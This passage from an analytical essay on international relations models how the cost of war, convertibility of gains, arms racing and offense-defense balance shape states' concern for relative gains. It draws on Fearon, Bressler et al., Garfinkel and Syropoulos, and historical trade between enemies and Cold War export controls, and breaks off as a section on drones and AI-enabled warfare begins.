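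The limit of a third is too strict, however, because B does not have to match A unit for unit. Suppose each unit of A's lead in arms adds ten percentage points to its chance of winning. With a prize of 10 and a cost of war of 1, A attacks only if it leads by more than 1 unit. If A spends half its gain, or 1.5 units, on arms, B needs to spend only 0.5 to prevent an attack. B would then reject the deal only if it expected A to spend more than two thirds of its gain on arms. If war costs more than 2, B has no reason to reject the deal even if A spends its whole gain on arms. A higher cost of war therefore reduces what B must spend on arms and makes an attack less likely.

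A may also decide that arming is pointless if it knows that B can and will respond, because its spending would then bring no advantage. Neither state then spends anything extra, and B's ability to arm is enough for it to keep its whole gain.

### Keeping up

Morrow's reasoning works best for gains that arrive as ordinary income, which A must divide between arms and consumption, so that spending on arms reduces its gain. But some gains add to military strength without reducing consumption. A factory that learns to make better engines for lorries may also make better engines for tanks. *Free Trade and Arms Races* (Reuveny and Maxwell, 1998) included a technological spillover from production to national security in its model of trading rivals for this sort of reason. When the spillover is large, the share of A's gain that goes to the defence ministry is a poor measure of the threat to B.

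In the original version of the worked example, A already gets its military advantage of 2 units free, since it enjoys all 6 of its units and becomes stronger as well. Suppose B can now buy arms. To prevent an attack, B must reduce A's lead to c, which costs it 2 − c. Its total from signing is then 7 + c, the same as when it bought A off, and it refuses if c is below 1. B's ability to arm has helped, but A's preference for spending on civilian goods no longer matters. B may be even worse off if money cannot buy what A has learned.

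Arming in reply also takes time. Fearon pointed out in his draft paper *Arming and Arms Races* (2011) that arms in Powell's 1993 model do not accumulate from one period to the next, so the model fits decisions about how many soldiers to employ each year better than decisions about building up a stock of tanks or missiles. In Fearon's model, weapons accumulate and a state can try to get ahead before its rival can react.

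In one of his cases, an attacker needs one and a half times as many arms as the defender to win. State A has 5 units and state B has 4, so A cannot yet win. If A builds one more unit and B does nothing, A leads 6 to 4 and can attack successfully. If both build one, A leads only 6 to 5 and cannot. B can afford the extra unit either way, but it has to decide before it sees what A has done.

Neither state can safely follow a fixed plan. If A expected B to build, A would not waste money on another unit. B could then save its money too, but if A expected that, it would build and attack. Fearon found that each state has to leave its choice partly to chance, so that the other cannot predict it. When arms are cheap or the states care a great deal about the future, B, the weaker state, almost always builds and A almost never does. A small chance of war remains. B must also pay for arms that turn out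 to be unnecessary, which reduces its gain from trade just as the cost of matching weapons it can see does.

The comparison of 3 units with 1 depends on B's money buying as much security as A's. If A's arms industry were twice as efficient, B would have to spend 2 units to offset each unit of A's spending, and the limit would fall from a third to a sixth. If B could offset each unit of A's arms with half a unit of defences, the limit would rise to two thirds. Dulles's memo was partly a bet on a difference of this kind, since he thought the Soviet economy would fail first. Fearon also examined two states that build arms at different speeds. The faster one ends up with more or better weapons, and the race may end in war, but the danger starts only after both have been building for some time.

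Finally, Morrow's argument compares B's gain from trade with the arms A buys out of its own gain, but trade can also change how much either state wants to arm. Reuveny and Maxwell found that free trade could lead rivals to hold more weapons or fewer, depending on how much the states valued an extra unit of weapons relative to other things.

In the model in *Arming in the global economy* (Garfinkel, Syropoulos and Yotov, 2020), trade between adversaries reduces each state's incentive to arm, for any given level of arms on the other side. If the two states have a similar mix of resources, both arm less and both benefit. If their resources differ, one may arm more and trade may not benefit both, but their total spending on arms still falls.

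Trade at world prices can have the opposite effect when the two states dispute a resource such as oil or water. Garfinkel, Skaperdas and Syropoulos (2013) showed that free trade may then increase arming so much that the extra security costs outweigh the ordinary gains from trade. If the prize in the worked example were an oil field, and access to the world market raised its value from 10 to 30, each unit of arms would move three times as much wealth from one state to the other, so both states would have more reason to buy arms. One or both might be better off if neither traded. Yet free trade is always an equilibrium in the paper's model, and sometimes it has the features of a prisoner's dilemma. In that case, both states open their markets and both end up worse off than if neither had, even if their gains from trade are exactly equal.

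## Arms, attack and the offense-defense balance in later models, 2018 to 2025

In the worked example so far, a state has been equally likely to win a war whether it strikes first or second. *Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) presents a model in which attackers can have an advantage and states choose their own arms. The model helps explain when a relative gain is dangerous, because a state that is only just deterred may need only a small gain before an attack looks worthwhile.

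### Fearon's war constraint

Each period, two states decide how much of their income to spend on arms. After seeing each other's choices, each decides whether to attack. If neither attacks, they bargain over issues such as a border or fishing rights, and the better-armed state gets the larger share. Then the next period begins. If there is a war, the winner takes the disputed issues and the loser's territory and never needs arms again, while the loser gets nothing from then on.

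Because arms bring a better share of the disputed issues, a state has a reason to buy them even when it expects no attack. It therefore need not choose its arms level partly at random, as it does in Fearon's 2011 draft. Competition over the issues can also push both states to buy more arms than they need for safety. Both would then gain from an agreement to cut back, but only as far as the war constraint, the lowest arms level at which neither state would gain by suddenly arming and attacking.

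The following example, whose numbers are not Fearon's, shows how to find it. Each state has an income of 10 a year, and the disputed issues are worth 2 a year, which equally armed states split evenly. If each spends *a* on arms, peace is worth 11 − *a* per year to each. The winner of a war would have 15 a year, made up of its own income of 10, all 2 from the disputed issues and 6 from the conquered territory, minus 3 for lasting damage.

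A state that plans to attack can put a whole year's income into arms. If it cares a great deal about the future, one lean year hardly matters beside an endless stream of 15s, so it spends all 10. Under a formula that Fearon suggested, its chance of winning is then

10r / (10r + a)

where r is the number of defending units that one attacking unit can match. At an r of 1, attack and defense are balanced. At 0.2, an attacker needs five times the defender's arms for an even chance. The war constraint is the smallest *a* for which peace is worth at least as much as an attack:

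11 − a ≥ 15 × 10r / (10r + a)

| r | Lowest arms level that keeps the peace | Attacker's chance of winning at that level | Value of peace to each state |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.67 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 0.60 | 9 |
| 0.4 | none | – | – |

When r rises from 0.2 to 0.3, the two states need twice as many arms to deter each other, but an attack would be slightly less likely to succeed than before. The heavier arms burden makes peace less valuable, so peace lasts only if an attack is also less likely to succeed. Evidence that conquest has become harder therefore does not prove that new weapons favour the defender.

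When r is 0.4, no level of arms prevents war. A small army does not deter an attack, and a large one costs so much that a state would rather gamble on a war that ends the expense. Fearon traced this explanation for war to Immanuel Kant, who described it in 1795.

A higher cost of war can offset an offensive advantage. If the winner loses 4 a year to lasting damage instead of 3, peace becomes possible again at an r of 0.4 when each side has 3 units of arms.

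Larger gains from trade can raise or lower the arms each state needs. Suppose that r is 0.3 and that trade adds 1 a year to what each state consumes. If a war would end the trade, trade makes peace more valuable without making victory more valuable, so the arms each state needs fall from 2 to about 1.1. But trade may also make territory more valuable, for instance by creating a market for what its mines produce. If the winner could keep both states' extra units, the arms each needs would rise to about 2.2, or to about 2.8 if the states could also spend the extra income on weapons. The two states gain equally in all of these cases, so trade can increase the danger between rivals even when neither gains more than the other.

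### Why the middle can be worst

Fearon was mainly interested in when peace can last and how much states must spend on arms to keep it. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, extended his model to cover how the two states fare when peace fails. In the simplest version, each has an income of 1 per period and arms that cost *a*. Peace is worth

(1 − a + s/2) / (1 − δ)

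and war is worth

1 − a + p × [s − c + δ(1 + t)] / (1 − δ)

Here s is the value of the disputed issues, t the value of the loser's territory, c the cost of war, p the chance of winning, and δ the weight a state puts on each period relative to the one before. The state pays for its arms in every period of peace but only once if it goes to war, so expensive deterrence makes war more attractive, as in Powell's 1993 model.

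Bressler and colleagues cite Nazi Germany as an example. Its military spending rose from 1 percent of national product in 1933 to 20 percent by 1938, and a senior army official, Friedrich Fromm, warned that completing the programme without going to war would badly damage the economy. But Hitler had armed for conquest from the start, so the case shows at most that rearmament made it harder to turn back.

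If war is costly enough, a state will prefer peace even to an attack that is certain to succeed. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic Victory condition. When states choose their own arms, it holds if c is greater than s/2 + δt, because a victory adds only the other half of the issues and the loser's territory. With the earlier numbers, lasting damage would have to exceed 7 a year, and neither state would then need arms. This is the strongest form of Powell's argument about the cost of war, because a relative gain cannot give A a reason to attack if A would not attack even with victory guaranteed.

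When war costs less than that, the offense-defense balance matters. With a large enough defensive advantage, peace is the only equilibrium, and with a large enough offensive advantage, war is. Between these extremes, peace may depend on what each side expects the other to do. If attackers have the advantage, a state that expects an attack does better to strike as well, so two states that both prefer peace can end up at war. Fearon had thought this danger was always present. Bressler and colleagues point out that it disappears when defenders have the advantage, because a state that expects an attack then does better to wait for it.

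Offensive advantage makes peace more expensive, as in Fearon's model. Its effect on states already at war depends on how much they care about the future. Perfectly patient states spend everything they have on winning, so a further shift towards offense does not change their spending. States that give more weight to the present hold some resources back, and they hold back more as the attacker's advantage grows, because extra arms then have less effect on the war's outcome.

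Extra arms make the most difference when attack and defense are balanced. Suppose each side has 10 units and the attacker adds one. With attack and defense balanced, the attacker's chance of winning rises from 50 to 52.4 percent. If one attacking unit can match nine defending ones, the chance rises only from 90 to 90.8 percent. If the attacker needs nine units to match one defending unit, the chance rises from 10 to 10.9 percent. The balance also affects convertibility, because the weapons that A could buy with a relative gain would shift the odds most when neither attack nor defense had much of an advantage.

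Bressler and colleagues use Napoleon's campaigns to illustrate the point. In Central Europe his troops could live off rich farmland and the enemy capitals were close, so he attacked with the army he already had. In 1805 he invaded Austria with 210,000 men and occupied Vienna in just over two months. The next year he invaded Prussia with 160,000 and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and much larger, which favoured the defender, and Napoleon spent the first half of 1812 preparing an army of 685,000. The pattern fits the model, but Russia eventually fielded 428,000 troops, so he might have wanted a bigger army there regardless of the offense-defense balance.

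In the most elaborate version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each with the same cost. An operation either decides the war or ends in stalemate, in which case the two sides have to fight another. The chance of a stalemate is 1/(r + 1), so a war takes (r + 1)/r operations on average. That is five operations when r is one quarter, two when attack and defense are balanced, and 1.25 when r is 4. (The manuscript prints the fraction upside down in its cost formula, but its argument follows the correct version.)

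An offensive advantage can therefore make force more usable by improving the attacker's odds and by shortening the war, which lowers its cost. Nuclear weapons that survive a first strike make war far more costly, even for a successful attacker.

Together, these effects make the two states' combined welfare follow a U shape as offense improves. When offense starts out very weak, improving it lowers welfare because the states need more arms to keep the peace. After peace has broken down and attackers have gained the upper hand, welfare rises again because states fight with a smaller share of their resources and wars end sooner. A sudden, large improvement in offense could leave states better off on average by replacing an expensive peace with a quick war that permanently ends the rivalry.

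Bressler and colleagues find support in the unification of Japan and China. Professional armies and siege cannon helped three successive warlords unite Japan by 1600, after more than a century of civil war, and a long peace followed. In China, where siege engines had weakened the old fortifications, the ruler of Qin conquered the rival kingdoms in nine years. But his dynasty collapsed about fifteen years later. A war that ends one rivalry may also move the fighting elsewhere. Toyotomi Hideyoshi, one of the three Japanese warlords, had a vast idle army after his victories and invaded Korea in 1592, starting a war that killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. The model's average also obscures the outcome for the loser, whose payoff is zero for ever.

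The manuscript includes several caveats about its result. Strong defense remains the best case, and voluntary union would be better than conquest. Governments have also often overestimated how well an attack would go. Austria-Hungary expected a swift victory over Serbia in 1914, as Germany did over the Soviet Union in 1941 and Iraq did over Iran in 1980, and all three wars lasted years. The balance can change during a war. The Soviet Union had enough territory to lose battles and learn from them, whereas France fell too quickly in 1940 to adapt.

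Bressler and colleagues suggest that much of the world may meet the Pyrrhic Victory condition because of the nine nuclear-armed states and their protection of allies. This would be reassuring if future cyberweapons or AI-enabled weapons favoured attackers, although effective missile defences would weaken the protection nuclear weapons give. Their model leaves out accidental nuclear war, the harm to other countries and the temptation to attack a state before its new nuclear force is secure, so they do not conclude that making war more destructive is always safer.

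### Striking first in the worked example

To add an attacker's advantage to the worked example, suppose that striking first raises a state's chance of winning by b. If both states try to strike first, each is equally likely to do so, as Bressler and colleagues assume, so the advantage cancels out on average.

After the deal, A has a relative gain of 2. With convertibility m and a prize of V, it attacks if

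(b + 2m) × V > c

Without the deal, the two states are equally strong, and each would attack if b × V > c. When b and m are both 0.1 and the prize is 10, a state would attack if the cost of war is below 1 without the deal, or below 3 with it. The relative gain therefore decides whether there is a war only when the cost is between 1 and 3.

| Convertibility (m) | Cost of war (c) | Without the deal | With the deal | B's total if it refuses | B's total if it signs | B's choice |
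|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.5 | war | war | 7.5 | 6.5 | refuses |
| 0.1 | 2 | peace | war | 8 | 5 | refuses |
| 0.1 | 4 | peace | peace | 8 | 9 | signs |
| 0.02 | 0.5 | war | war | 7.5 | 8.1 | signs |
| 0.02 | 1.2 | peace | war | 8 | 7.4 | refuses |
| 0.02 | 2 | peace | peace | 8 | 9 | signs |

When the cost of war is below 1, attacking is worthwhile however the two states divide the gains. Even with an equal split, each state would attack the other. Unlike in the original example, refusing the deal does not prevent war, though B may still refuse so that it can fight on even terms. If the deal barely changes the odds of winning, as when m is 0.02, B does better to accept the deal, take its extra unit and then fight.

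The fifth row is more surprising because B now refuses the deal at a cost of 1.2, whereas in the original example it never refused when m was 0.02. Without the deal, either state would get 4.8 from attacking and gets 5 from peace, so the two only just deter each other. The deal raises what A expects from an attack to 5.2. B would therefore lose the peace by signing, which is a much greater loss than four percentage points in the odds. An offensive advantage can thus make even a barely convertible gain dangerous if war is already close to being worthwhile.

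The first-strike bonus also leaves less room to redivide the gains. At a cost of 2 and an m of 0.1, without the bonus, any split that gives A between 4 and 6 of the deal's 10 units is safe. The bonus narrows that range to between 4.5 and 5.5. A defensive advantage has the opposite effect. If attacking lowered a state's chance of winning by 0.1, A would attack after the original deal only at a cost below 1. B could then safely sign at a cost of 1.5, which would be too low without the defensive advantage.

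Where the table shows peace, it holds only if neither state expects the other to attack. Suppose the two have no deal and war costs 2. Each gets 5 if both keep the peace, but a state that expects an attack would get 2 by waiting and 3 by attacking too, so fear of attack alone could start a war. The example also keeps m fixed as b changes. If extra arms matter less when attackers have a large advantage, m would eventually fall as b rose, and the range of costs in which relative gains determine whether the states fight would narrow.

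### Destruction and lost trade

How destructive a war must be to keep the peace depends partly on whether the two sides are armed. Suppose two unarmed countries each produce 50 units and could lose all of it to an invader. Either could make a few weapons and end up with all 100 units, less whatever the war destroyed. In Garfinkel and Syropoulos's model (*Self-enforcing peace agreements that preserve the status quo*, 2021), an unarmed peace between two such equals is stable only if war would destroy at least half of the output. If invaders could seize only half of each country's output, a war that destroyed a third of all output would be enough.

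*Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) revised the model of *International Trade and Stable Resolutions of Resource Disputes*, in which countries either fight once over a resource or stay armed and keep negotiating. The model has two periods, and a country that wins a war in the first has the whole resource in the second.

Suppose that the resource is worth 100 in each period and that trade brings no gains. If two equal countries settle peacefully, each spends 25 on arms in each period and gets half of the remaining 50, for a total of 50 over the two periods. But a country that expects its rival to settle could spend about 46 on arms and attack. It would have a 65 percent chance of winning the 29 units left in the first period and all 100 in the second, for an expected gain of about 84 before any destruction. Attacking is therefore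 better than settling unless war permanently destroys at least about 40 percent of the resource.

That figure assumes the countries care as much about the second period as about the first. If they gave the second period half as much weight, a war would have to destroy only about 29 percent for peace to hold. Concern for the future thus makes peace harder to keep, whereas it helps sustain cooperation in a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where neither player can eliminate the other.

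Peace lasts if war is destructive enough, even when the gains from trade are small. When war is less destructive, the prospect of losing trade can still keep the peace. If war destroys nothing and both periods count equally, the paper's threshold implies that trade must raise what each country gets from a given amount of the resource by about 54 percent for peace to last. Trade on that scale would also cut each country's arms spending from 25 to 19 in each period. A country that took a larger share of the resource would leave its partner with less to sell, and would have to pay more for its partner's goods.

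Few rivals gain close to 54 percent from trading with each other. If the model is roughly right, fear of losing trade can help prevent a war that would already be quite destructive, but it is unlikely to prevent one that would do little damage.

Whether two countries are safer with equal resources depends on the model. In the 2021 model, the poorer country has more to gain by attacking an unarmed neighbour, so an unarmed peace requires fairly equal resources. A rich country can sometimes preserve the peace by giving some of its resources to a poor one. But in the 2025 model, if neither destruction nor trade is enough to keep all pairs of countries at peace, an armed peace is stable only between countries with very unequal resources. Equals spend the most on arms, so each would save the most by eliminating the other. In an unequal pair, the small country has little chance of winning a war,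 and the large one doesn't have to spend much to keep it in check.

*Problems of Commitment in Arming and War* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2018) considers wars that do extra damage to the loser's output. If the two sides arm before deciding whether to fight, they settle. But if they can commit to war or peace before they arm, the richer side may prefer war, as long as the overall destruction is mild. The extra damage matters less to the richer side, because the poorer side has less to seize, and also gives the poorer side less reason to arm. The poorer side can sometimes prevent the war by handing over some of its resources, although this leaves the two even more unequal.

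A relative gain for the stronger state can therefore threaten the peace or help preserve it, depending on why the states might fight. In the worked example, A's gain can only threaten the peace, because A and B start out equally strong and the gain brings A closer to attacking.

The 2025 paper's results on trade also depend on how much trade a war would stop. The basic model has only two countries, so a war leaves the winner with nobody to trade with. Garfinkel and Syropoulos point out that peace would be less stable if a country could keep trading with neutral countries while it fought. A neutral country could counter this by threatening to cut off trade with any country that went to war.

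## What trade between rivals and enemies shows

Two kinds of trade come close to separating convertibility from the cost of war. The first is trade between countries that are already fighting. They evidently find force usable, so what they still sell each other should depend mostly on convertibility. The second is trade between the Western allies and the Soviet Union, whose weapons would have made an all-out war ruinous for both. The allies still refused for decades to sell goods that the Soviet armed forces could have used.

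### Rivals before the two world wars

Liberman (1996) argued in *Trading with the Enemy* that fear of a rival's gains would not hold back economic cooperation after the Cold War. In a world of several great powers, alliances can shift, so a state that cuts its trade with one of them is unlikely to become much safer. Liberman also expected trade between the countries that threaten each other most to produce small relative gains. Starting an economic quarrel may also make a rival more dangerous.

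In the worked example, a third country can remove B's reason to refuse the deal. Suppose war costs 1 and B refuses, but A makes a similar deal with a third country and gains 2.5 units instead of 3. B has gained nothing, so A's chance of beating it is 0.75, compared with 0.7 if B had signed. A attacks either way, leaving B with 4.5 if it refuses and 6 if it signs, so B signs. Refusing protects B only if A can get no more than a third of its gain from B's deal elsewhere.

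Liberman also thought that earlier studies claiming to find governments seeking relative gains had drawn exaggerated conclusions, because they did not separate policies meant to make a country safer from policies meant to make it richer. The objection seems to apply to Grieco's study of the Tokyo Round, and perhaps to Michael Mastanduno's 1991 article on America's response to Japanese industrial policy. A government that keeps a foreign partner out of its aircraft industry may fear the partner's air force, or it may just want to keep the jobs and profits at home. Only fear of the air force would support Powell's mechanism.

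Liberman studied Britain's trade with Germany before the First World War and American trade with Japan before the Second, and concluded that relative gains had not been very important in either case. The trade was large. In 1910, Germany supplied a tenth of Britain's imports and bought about a twelfth of its exports, according to British figures in Mariya Grinberg's book *Trade in War*. Japan bought more than 80 percent of its oil from the United States until the American embargo of 1941. Japan then attacked Pearl Harbor, which fits Liberman's warning about economic quarrels.

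Both pairs traded even though force was usable, and both later fought, but this counts against Powell only if the government that allowed the trade expected a war. Gartzke and Lupu (2012), in *Trading on Preconceptions*, point out that in the decades before 1914 the highly interdependent European powers generally settled their crises without bloodshed. The war began in the less integrated east and drew in the western powers through their alliances. British ministers who had seen earlier crises pass may have thought war with Germany fairly unlikely, though in 1911 they set up a committee to decide what trade to allow during such a war. Liberman's cases show that future enemies can trade on a large scale, but they are weaker evidence about why. Britain might have ignored Germany's gains because it expected peace, or because Germany could have bought the same goods from someone else.

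### What enemies sell each other

*Wartime Commercial Policy and Trade between Enemies* (Grinberg, 2021) studies countries that were already at war. A government at war knows that its trading partner will use force against it. Morrow's point that a state can match a rival's new weapons out of its own gains from trade is also less reassuring in wartime, because most of the state's resources already go to the war. Even so, Britain allowed some trade with its enemies until 1 October 1918, about six weeks before the armistice.

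According to Grinberg, governments decide product by product, allowing trade in a product if the enemy could not convert it into military strength before the expected end of the war. Conversion times vary widely, and not only between military and civilian goods. Wheat can become bread for soldiers in less than a day, while a bolt takes about 22 months to become part of a finished F-35 fighter. In the worked example m was a fixed number, but here it depends on how long the war is expected to last. If the war is expected to end in six months, a good that takes nine months to convert has an m of roughly zero.

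Governments also allow trade in some products that the enemy could use in time to help it in the current war, if losing the trade would do too much damage to their own economy and so to their security in later wars. The more a war threatens a state's survival, the more future income from trade the state will give up.

Grinberg tested the theory on Britain in the First World War because trade with the enemy should have been least likely in a long, total war. She used the minutes of the committee that planned the policy and a dataset of 2,714 descriptions of products that Britain barred from export during the war. Britain barred 966 of these at some point specifically to keep them from the enemy. The rest might have been needed at home.

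The committee expected a fairly short war. Its members agreed to ban arms and to allow goods used only in civilian manufacturing, which they called "innocent". They disagreed about raw materials, which could not help the German army quickly but would bring Germany revenue. The committee eventually recommended banning several of them, but the Cabinet refused. When war came, Britain banned direct trade with Germany but let most goods go through neutral countries. The first lists covered 34 kinds of goods that could not leave Britain at all and another 59 that could not go to Germany's neighbours.

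Britain still allowed even machine guns to be exported, because they were widely thought to be useful only in wars of attrition. It banned the export of picks and shovels in November 1914, as trench warfare set in, but didn't ban machine gun exports until February 1915, when hopes of a return to mobile warfare had faded. The delay over machine guns was a mistake about convertibility. Historians have to find out what officials believed at the time, because a modern expert's estimate of how useful the guns were would predict the wrong policy.

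No records give the conversion time of each product, so Grinberg used its place in the manufacturing process as a rough guide. On average, Britain banned finished goods after 287 days of war, intermediate goods after 371, raw materials after 543, and substitutes, from which an enemy might recover scarce materials, after 694. It banned military saddles from the start, the leather for making them in October 1914, and the machines for making harnesses only in December 1917.

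Officials might have banned items in this order simply because they started with the most obvious ones and tightened the rules as the war went on. A better test is whether the bans slowed when leaders became more hopeful. Grinberg coded a war as short if leaders expected it to end before troops had to spend a winter near the battlefield.

| Period | War that British leaders expected | New bans on exports to the enemy per month |
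|---|---|---|
| August to October 1914 | short | 27.0 |
| November 1914 to February 1915 | long | 20.8 |
| March to May 1915 | short | 6.3 |
| June to October 1915 | long | 30.0 |
| November 1915 to January 1916 | short | 12.0 |
| February 1916 to December 1917 | long | 16.8 |

The first figure includes the lists that Britain issued when the war began. After those lists, Britain added an average of about 9 bans a month when its leaders expected a short war and 19 when they expected a long one. Steady tightening would not produce the two lulls. But there were only two, and dating them required judging what a divided government expected. The theory also implies that Britain should have lifted some bans in March 1915, when the prime minister, Herbert Asquith, predicted victory by June. Instead, Britain kept adding bans, but more slowly.

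Britain had a different reason for allowing imports from Germany. It gave merchants licences to buy German dyes and potash because its industries could not get enough of them elsewhere. It cut back these licences as the war became more threatening, and after August 1916 it allowed only hosiery needles and the occasional publication. Continued trade is therefore poor evidence that Britain thought Germany could not convert its gains, since Britain sometimes traded because it needed the goods.

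*Trade in War* acknowledges that the ban on direct trade does not fit the theory. Officials introduced the ban because they feared public anger, and they originally meant it to last only the first few weeks, when there would be few ships and trains to spare for trade anyway. Business lobbying seems to have mattered less. Lead merchants persuaded the government to narrow a ban on "lead, in all forms", but it still covered the kinds with military uses.

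The British record is good evidence that governments judge an enemy's gain partly by how soon it could become military strength, which supports the convertibility part of Powell's mechanism. The record cannot show that a high cost of war would have made Britain stop caring about Germany's gains, because the war had already begun.

### German dyes for Russia

Germany dominated the world market for dyes before the First World War. It banned their export in August 1914 because its enemies could use some of them to make explosives and others to colour uniforms or paint ships. But German buyers took only 10 to 15 percent of what the industry made, so the government soon licensed sales to neutral countries. It limited those countries to three quarters of their usual purchases so that they would have none to pass on to Germany's enemies.

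In December 1916 a German official responsible for the chemical industry proposed selling dyes to Russia, which was at war with Germany and would pay extremely high prices. The naval office warned that some of the products, such as paint that keeps ships' hulls clean, would directly help the enemy, but the finance ministry wanted to sell as fast as possible. Germany and Russia concluded a deal by the end of February 1917.

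*Trade in War* connects the sale to a change in German expectations. On 1 February Germany had resumed unrestricted submarine warfare, which the navy said would force Britain to surrender within six months. If the navy was right, Russia would not have time to use what it bought. But the sale was proposed before the January meeting at which the Kaiser approved the submarine campaign. *Trade in War* also concedes that the belief in a quick victory may have come from desperation, and that Germany's need for foreign currency outweighed its concerns about security. Selling for that reason does not fit the theory, under which a state fighting for survival should give up revenue to keep useful goods from its enemy.

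The price suggests another explanation. Germany was selling dyes through Sweden at least 60 percent above the market price, and it could spend the money on its own war effort. At a high enough price, the seller may gain more militarily than the buyer, even if the buyer can use the goods at once. If that happened here, a government was still thinking about relative gains, but conversion time was not the deciding factor.

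Some other wars also fit the theory poorly. Britain and Argentina cut off trade at once in the Falklands War of 1982, as India and Pakistan did in the Kargil War of 1999, although each war lasted less than three months. India and Pakistan had traded throughout their first war over Kashmir, which ran from 1947 to 1949. Leaders may have misjudged how long these wars would last, and a government that trades little with its enemy loses almost nothing by stopping that trade to please an angry public. Still, a theory based on the expected length of a war would suggest that trade would continue in the two short wars and stop in the long one.

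### Why the West kept its export controls

A rival's gains are harder to ignore in peacetime because there is no date after which they stop mattering. *Trade in War* notes that an embargo on arms or advanced technology has to last indefinitely, since the rival can catch up once it ends. A machine tool that takes ten years to improve an army would be safe to sell during a short war, but might worry a government at peace. But a rival at peace may spend its gains on pensions rather than weapons, and its trading partners cannot legally stop other countries from supplying it.

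In 1949 the United States and its allies set up the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) to agree on what to withhold from the Soviet bloc. The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb the same year. CoCom lasted until 1994, and for most of that time a full-scale war would have destroyed much of both sides. If a high enough cost of war ends relative-gains concerns, the survival of the controls beyond the 1950s is puzzling.

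One answer is that the two sides could still have fought a smaller war. Suppose that all-out war would cost each side 100, but they could fight over a local dispute worth 4 at a cost of 0.5 each. With an m of 0.1, a relative gain of 2 adds 0.8 to what the stronger side expects from a local war, which is more than the war would cost it, so it attacks. *Trade in War* similarly predicts that any war between states with secure nuclear forces would be short and peripheral. The possibility of a small war would explain controls on radar and jet engines, which matter from the first day of a war, better than it would explain controls on ordinary industrial goods. But if any small war counts, hardly any pair of rivals has a cost of war high enough to test Powell's claim.

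Superior forces might also bring concessions without a war. A government that can't credibly threaten to attack can still threaten to start a crisis that might escalate out of control, and the side with stronger conventional forces may be more willing to take that risk. Dulles's 1955 memo shows that at least one senior American expected military superiority to help in negotiations with a nuclear-armed Soviet Union. If he was right, relative gains matter even between states that would never deliberately fight, which is closer to Grieco's view than to Powell's.

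A more modest explanation is that Soviet gains were expensive to offset. In the early 1980s Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union computer-controlled milling equipment that could make quieter submarine propellers. The American navy had to spend more to track quieter submarines, even though they did not make a nuclear war worth fighting. The West does better to refuse a sale if offsetting it costs more than the sale earns, even if the West is certain that the extra spending would keep the peace.

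In this account, each side has to keep spending to keep the cost of war high. That fits Powell's guns-and-butter model better than his 1991 model. It would also explain why a government might sell wheat but withhold computers. According to *Trade in War*, the Soviet Union's lack of access to the American leap in computing power was a bigger problem than its general lack of trade with the West.

Governments may also have doubted that deterrence would hold. If defeat meant conquest, even a small chance of failure could be reason enough to turn down a deal. If such doubts led to the controls, the West should have relaxed them as Soviet nuclear forces grew and war became more clearly ruinous. CoCom's members did shorten their lists considerably in 1954 and 1958, but the end of the Korean War in 1953 and West European governments' wish for more trade with the East may also explain those cuts.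 The United States pushed for tighter controls after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, when nuclear war would have been no less destructive than before. Anger and a wish to punish Moscow explain that change better than a new estimate of the damage war would do.

Some West European countries supplied the Soviet Union with computing technology against American objections, even though they were closer to the Soviet army than the United States was. Fear of Soviet power cannot explain this, but alliance politics partly can. A French or West German company kept the whole profit from a sale, while the entire alliance shared the military risk. The sales therefore do not prove that these countries were less afraid than the United States.

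The United States needed CoCom because its own refusal to sell would have achieved little if its allies had sold the same goods. The Western camp could hope to act together because the Cold War divided the main industrial powers into two fairly stable camps, which also fits Liberman's argument about shifting alliances. Governments also restrict trade to show solidarity with a country under attack or to satisfy voters at home, and neither motive depends on anyone's relative gain.

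The keeping-up explanation seems the most convincing for advanced military technology, while alliance politics seems to best explain much of the variation between countries and over time. Under either explanation, states still cared about relative gains from the most convertible goods despite the prospect of a catastrophic war. This counts against the simplest reading of Powell's 1991 result. His broader approach can explain the controls if it adds limited wars or the expense of deterrence, but the controls are weaker evidence for a theory that has been adjusted to fit them.

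### What a clean test would need

Measuring gains in money can be misleading. According to *Trade in War*, a million dollars' worth of microchips can do far more for an economy than a million dollars' worth of chairs. A sale of truck engines that looked like an equal exchange in peacetime may become a relative loss for the seller in war, because the enemy can put the engines into military vehicles. The seller's government may measure its own gain by what the engine factory contributes to the national economy.

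A product can also help an army that never uses it. In November 1914 Sweden tried to buy German materials for making dyes and promised not to sell them, or anything made from them, to Britain. Germany still refused, because the imports would have let Sweden send its own materials to Britain. So a product's convertibility depends partly on what else the buyer has, and on whether the buyer's government can tax or redirect the resources the trade frees up.

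If we call a product convertible because a government banned it, we can explain any list of banned products after the event, which is the same problem we had with Grieco's k. Researchers therefore need estimates that officials made before they decided what to ban. The cost of war is even harder to measure, because there are no casualty figures for wars that deterrence prevented. Planners may also have had several possible wars in mind, each with its own cost and prize.

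An ideal comparison would follow the same two rivals as the expected cost of war rose, while their hostility, their technology and third countries' offers stayed much the same. It would include deals the rivals rejected as well as those they signed, and would need to separate fear from commercial ambition. One sign of fear would be a government dropping its objections to a deal, at the same price, once its partner agreed to verifiable limits on military use.

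We can't find such a comparison in history, but the CoCom lists could come closer to it than a simple count of years under embargo. If planners thought nuclear weapons meant any war would be short, they should have released steel and ordinary machinery but kept restricting radar. If they cared mainly about the expense of deterrence, they should have kept the strictest controls on whatever would have cost the West most to offset, including equipment useful only in a nuclear war that nobody intended to fight. If alliance politics mattered most, the lists should have changed more with quarrels between Washington and its allies than with either kind of military estimate.

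## Drones, autonomous weapons and cyberattacks: does AI make force cheaper?

Drones cost far less than tanks or bombers, and AI now does much of the work in some cyberattacks, but neither fact alone shows that war is cheap enough to revive relative-gains concerns. People who call force cheap may mean the price of a weapon, the cost of one operation or the expected cost of a whole war. The cost of an operation, such as a raid on an oil depot or a break-in to a ministry's network, includes the weapons that miss and the staff who plan it. The expected cost of a war, which is the only one of the three that corresponds to c in the worked example, covers every operation and everything the enemy destroys in return.

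### From the price of a weapon to the cost of a war

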